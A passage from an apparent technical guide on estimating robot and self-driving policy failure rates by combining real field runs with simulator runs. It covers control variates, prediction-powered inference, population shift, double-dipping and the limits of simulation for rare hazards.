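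A replay that shows no harm is weaker evidence, because the new policy may be safe or the simulation may lack whatever would have caused the harm, such as wet leaves or a cyclist who hesitates. Luo and colleagues warn that treating simulated results as equivalent to real ones can give misleading estimates, and propose a statistical way to combine the two.

The sim-to-real gap is also hardest to measure for harm to people, where it matters most. The high correlations come mainly from robot arms at tables and concern task success. Checking a simulated injury rate of 1 in 10,000 directly would take so many real runs that a team able to do them would hardly need the simulator. Most teams can more easily check a surrogate measure, such as whether the robot's closest distance to a person in each real run matches the distance in its replay. Good agreement would make the simulated near misses more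 credible, but it would not cover cases where the real camera fails to detect a person whom the simulated camera detects clearly.

Agreement in familiar conditions is also limited evidence that a simulator will be accurate in new ones. A simulator may match dry summer runs closely because the team tuned it on those runs. The fairest test is to predict the results in advance. Before the first snow, the team could simulate the snowy route, record the predicted failure rate, and then make 50 real runs once it snows. If the predicted rate was 4% and the robot fails ten times, the simulator is inaccurate for snow. Fifty runs would be too few to reveal a smaller error, such as a true failure rate of 8%.

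## Combining simulated and field runs in one estimate

Suppose a delivery robot has failed on 12 of 100 real runs, and a simulator has produced 90 failures in 900 runs of the same policy. If the team adds the two sets together, it gets 102 failures in 1,000 runs, or 10.2%, with a 95% interval of about 8.3% to 12.1%. The real runs alone give an interval of about 5.6% to 18.4%.

Nine tenths of the data come from the simulator, so the pooled interval is narrow, but the pooled rate also has most of the simulator's bias. If the simulator produces too few failures, adding simulated runs moves the pooled failure rate further below the true rate.

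The team can measure the simulator's error by also simulating the 100 real runs, for example by log replay. Each then becomes a paired run, with a real and a simulated result for the same conditions. Suppose the simulator reproduces 8 of the 12 real failures and adds none of its own, so it misses a third of them. Simulated failures are also more common in the other 900 runs (10%) than in these 100 (8%), which suggests that the real runs were slightly easier than usual. The true failure rate is therefore more likely to be above 12% than near the pooled figure.

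### Control variates

A control variate is a cheap measurement that tends to rise and fall with the one of interest. *Sim2Val*, by Luo and colleagues, uses simulated results in this way. With $n$ paired runs and $k$ simulated-only runs, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\beta\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j,$$

where $F_i$ is the real result of run $i$, $G_i$ is its simulated result, and $G'_j$ is the result of a simulated-only run. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the simulator counts. If both sets of runs come from the same population of conditions, the two terms with $\beta$ cancel on average, so the simulator's bias drops out however large it is.

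The best weight is

$$\beta=\frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F,G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

which is 0.86 in the example. The estimate is then $12+0.86\times(10-8)=13.7\%$, with an approximate 95% interval of 9.6% to 17.9%. This is narrower than the interval from the real runs alone, though much wider than the pooled one. At the best weight, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac1n\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\operatorname{Var}(F),$$

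where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results across runs. In the example $\rho$ is 0.8, so the variance falls by 58% and the 100 paired runs are as informative as about 236 real runs. With $\rho=0.3$ it would fall by only 8%, equal to about 109 real runs. The table shows what 100 paired runs are worth in other cases:

| Simulated-only runs | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.8$ | $\rho=0.95$ |
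|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 real runs | 147 real runs | 182 real runs |
| 900 | 109 | 236 | 533 |
| Unlimited | 110 | 278 | 1,026 |

Simulated runs can make the estimate much more precise if their results correlate strongly with field results, but if the correlation is weak, even a large number of them adds almost nothing. Unless the correlation is perfect, the number of field runs limits how precise the estimate can be, however many simulated runs are added.

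### Which correlation matters

This $\rho$ measures whether the simulator fails on the same runs as the real robot. It differs from the correlation across policies in the previous section, such as the 0.989 that Jeon and colleagues found for the average scores of eight policies. Suppose two policies fail on 10% and 20% of runs, both in simulation and on the real robot, but the simulated outcome of a run is unrelated to its real outcome. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, yet $\rho$ is zero for each, so pairing the runs does not improve the estimate.

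Correlation across policies can also hide biased rates, as it did in *DREAM* (2026), which tested three policies on two tasks in a simulated reconstruction of a robot's workspace. The correlations with real success were 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points too low in five of the six cases. (With only three policies, a random ranking would also be right one time in six.)

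### Results on the road and on four legs

Luo and colleagues tried the method on a car company's problem, using 138 real drives through intersections, simulated versions of the same drives under the same policy, and 781 further simulated drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, $\rho$ was 0.995 and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. They would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision without simulation. Even with a perfect simulator, the estimate could have been only as precise as one from $138+781=919$ real drives. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 simulated-only drives, the variance of the estimate for the same measure fell by 69.5%.

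These correlations are probably so high because each simulation started from a recording of the drive it had to match. If traffic left the car plenty of room during the real drive, it also did in the replay. The result is useful, but it concerns an average distance. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not estimate extremes such as the closest passes.

The same method barely reduced the variance for a four-legged robot. The robot followed speed commands for two seconds at a time, and the researchers measured the error between its actual and commanded speeds. With 200 pairs and 400 simulated-only runs, $\rho$ was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised $\rho$ to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, so the variance was only 6% lower than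 with 200 real runs.

According to the paper, this reduction would otherwise have required 38% more real tests. That figure appears to compare 200 real runs with 145 pairs, leaving out the 50 pairs used for training. When those pairs are included, the gain is equivalent to about 12 extra runs.

With few pairs, the method can even do harm, because the team has to estimate $\beta$ from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, work out the break-even point. For normally distributed results and unlimited simulation, the correlation must exceed

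$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}},$$

or the estimate will be less precise than one from real runs alone. The threshold is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.24 for 20. For the robot's 200 pairs it is 0.071, almost exactly the correlation that Luo and colleagues measured, so the 0.3% gain may not have been a gain at all.

Estimating $\beta$ and the average from the same runs also introduces a small bias and tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues describe a remedy called cross-fitting, in which the evaluation team splits the pairs in half, estimates $\beta$ on each half, applies each estimate to the other half and averages the two results. Cross-fitting raises the break-even correlation for 100 pairs to 0.14.

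### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed for other subjects, is nearly the same method. It combines a few careful measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model, and uses the cases that have both to correct the predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, though survey researchers had long used equivalent formulas.

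Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots and call their method SureSim. The estimate is the average simulated result over all $n+k$ runs, plus a correction that they call the rectifier:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+k}\sum_{\text{all runs}}G+\frac1n\sum_{\text{paired runs}}(F-G).$$

This is the control-variate estimate with $\beta$ fixed at $k/(n+k)$, which is close to 1 when there are many simulated runs. The team doesn't have to estimate $\beta$, but simulation then helps only if $F-G$ varies less than $F$.

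The methods also differ in their intervals. SureSim's intervals have guaranteed coverage with any number of runs, while *Sim2Val* relies on an estimated variance that can be too small when there are few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested both methods by treating one simulator as reality and another as the simulator, and found that adding simulated runs could worsen the coverage of the control-variate intervals.

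For the physical tests, a robot arm had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. The team generated a digital model of each object from a photograph and took more than 2,100 further objects from an existing library. Scores gave partial credit, from 0 for no grasp to 1 for success. Each estimate used 60 pairs:

| Policy | $\rho$ | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
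|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the first policy, the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. In a check that drew the same library objects repeatedly to produce 50,000 simulated runs, the intervals stopped shrinking within about 5,000 runs, at a width set by the 60 pairs.

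The last row is the most relevant to safety. The policy almost always succeeded, so the real scores had very little variation for a simulator to explain, and the simulated failures didn't occur on the same runs as the real ones. A robot that is good enough to release will often be in this position.

Some policies choose their actions partly at random, so the team used the same random seed for the simulated and real runs in each pair. A simulated gripper may also miss an object that the real one just catches, so the team ran each simulation from 20 starting points within a two-centimetre square and averaged the scores. For the diffusion policy, each real score was also an average over five positions, so each pair took five real runs and 100 simulated ones.

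### Estimates without matched pairs

Sometimes a team can't match a real run with a simulated one. It may not know exactly where the objects were, or it may have simulated an older policy. For these cases, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated result, $G$ in the control-variate formula, with a prediction of the real result. It uses whatever related data are available to train a model that makes this prediction from easily obtained information, such as a picture of the starting scene.

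In one test, a real arm had to stack a red cube on a green one. The team had 100 real runs, 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy, and 200 photographs of starting layouts on which no robot had run. A model learned from the simulated runs which layouts are difficult, such as those with the cubes far apart, and the photographs showed how common such layouts are. The team used cross-fitting, so they never corrected the model on runs it had learned from. The resulting estimate of the success rate was more precise than one from the real runs alone.

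Another test used a driving policy trained on American recordings and evaluated it on recordings from Germany, a country new to it. The model learned from the policy's earlier results in the United States and a limited number from Germany, then predicted the policy's results on 86,848 other German clips. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20%, about as much as adding 18–25% more German evaluations would. But the policy never controlled a car in Germany. The test measured the distance between the policy's planned position and the recorded car's position three seconds later, so it gives no evidence about crashes.

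The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from an experiment that used results for five earlier versions of a policy to help evaluate a sixth, with a simulator in place of real road tests. In the same experiment, a simpler method that gave predictions full weight ($\beta$ fixed at 1) had nearly three times the variance of ordinary testing, because 257 scenes were too few to average the predictions over. Choosing $\beta$ from the data instead brought the variance about 34% below that of ordinary testing.

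Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, keep simulated results out of the estimate. Their method bets against every possible value of the robot's average score, much like the anytime-valid tests for stopping a trial, and rejects a value once the winnings from betting against it reach 20. The method uses a bank of simulators to set the stakes, giving more weight to those that best predict the real results. Only real results settle the bets, so poor simulators can widen the interval of unrejected values but can't invalidate it.

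The intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods in tests that included a walking humanoid and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum. With 30 real runs or fewer, they were 32% narrower. Chen and Weng had no matching simulator for the pendulum tests and used a bank of invented distributions, so the improvement there came from trying many plausible averages and spreads, not from simulating the robot. With a biased bank, the intervals were on average 23% narrower, but this varied so widely that some were probably wider than those of the other methods.

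### When the simulated runs come from another population

Paired and simulated-only runs must represent the same target population. Suppose the robot fails on 2% of dry runs and 12% of rainy ones, while the simulator gives 2% and 8%. It rains on 10% of the paired runs but on 30% of the simulated-only runs, because the team likes to simulate difficult weather. With $\beta=1$, the expected results are:

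| | 10% rain | 30% rain |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Simulated failure rate | 2.6% | 3.8% |

The combined estimate is $3.0-2.6+3.8=4.2\%$, which is wrong for both populations. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) explains that, in general, such a shift changes the quantity being estimated, so the analyst must choose a target and adjust for the difference. If the team had recorded the weather, it could reweight the simulated-only runs to 10% rain.

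The SureSim tests may have had a mild form of this problem. In the second row of the table above, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation on copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the library objects. The formula lowers the estimate by almost 5 points because of this gap, on the assumption that the real objects were easier than average. If the library objects are instead harder than the ones the robot will meet, that correction is a mistake. The team treated its 120 objects as an approximation of the real population because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists.

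A loose pairing is less serious, since it lowers $\rho$ and widens the interval without biasing the estimate. But the team has to build the paired and unpaired simulations the same way. If engineers correct the friction and lighting by hand for the paired runs only, the gap measured on those runs will be smaller than the gap for the other simulations.

Tuning the simulator on the paired runs is worse. A team that adjusts the simulator until it agrees with all 100 real results will measure a gap of zero, and the combined estimate will be the simulator's failure rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this double-dipping and shows that it makes intervals too narrow. The team should tune on other runs or use cross-fitting.

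### Hazards that the simulator leaves out

Suppose the simulator contains no glass doors, and the robot hits one on 1 in 500 real runs. There is an 82% chance that none of the 100 paired runs includes such a collision, in which case the combined estimate omits the hazard. If a real run does include a collision, its simulated counterpart has none, so the correction counts the collision in full. Even then, the team learns no more about glass doors than it would from 100 real runs without a simulator.

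The problem described in the previous section still applies to hazards that the simulator does include. Checking how often the simulator misses a rare collision takes about as many real runs as bounding the collision rate directly.

Software may give a very precise answer that hides this problem. If none of the 100 real runs causes harm, the real results don't vary, so the control-variate formula gives a $\beta$ of zero, an estimated rate of zero and an interval with no width. The team should then report the zero-event bound of 3% or use a surrogate measure.

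Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how often Japan's prime minister appeared on screen in television news, using a face-recognition program and human checks of 67,062 video frames. The program missed 18% of the appearances. When they averaged its output and ignored the checks, only about 20% of their 95% intervals contained the true figure. The checks could correct this because the prime minister appeared in 11% of frames. A few hundred checks could not correct for missed collisions that happen once in 10,000 runs, because they would probably include no collisions.

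### Few real sites

The news footage also resembles robot trials because neighbouring frames are alike, as are runs at one site. The frames came from 2,266 broadcasts. When Broska and Howes treated the frames as independent, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 25–54% of the time. Accounting for the grouping by broadcast raised this to 93–95% in all but one setting, where people had checked only about 5% of the broadcasts.

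Predictions added little precision when people had checked some frames in most broadcasts. The error fell by 17% when they had checked a twentieth of the frames, and by at most 5% when they had checked more. Most of the remaining error came from which broadcasts were sampled, and more predictions for the same broadcasts could not reduce it.

Suppose a robot's true failure rate varies between sites with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the team has made 20 paired runs at each of five sites. No number of additional simulated runs at those sites can bring the standard error of the average failure rate over all sites below $4/\sqrt5 \approx 1.8$ points.

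Simulating other sites can help if the team has scanned or recorded them, because the team can then estimate whether the five real sites were easy or hard. But the simulator's error probably differs between sites, perhaps because it simulates flat streets more accurately than cobbles. If that error has a standard deviation of 3 points and $\beta$ is 1, the standard error of the combined estimate cannot fall below $3/\sqrt5=1.3$ points, even with simulations of a thousand sites.

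In the news example, where a twentieth of the frames were checked, the error nearly doubled when whole broadcasts were checked instead of scattered frames. If the robot team split its 100 real runs into five paired runs at each of 20 sites, the two limits would fall to 0.9 and 0.7 points.
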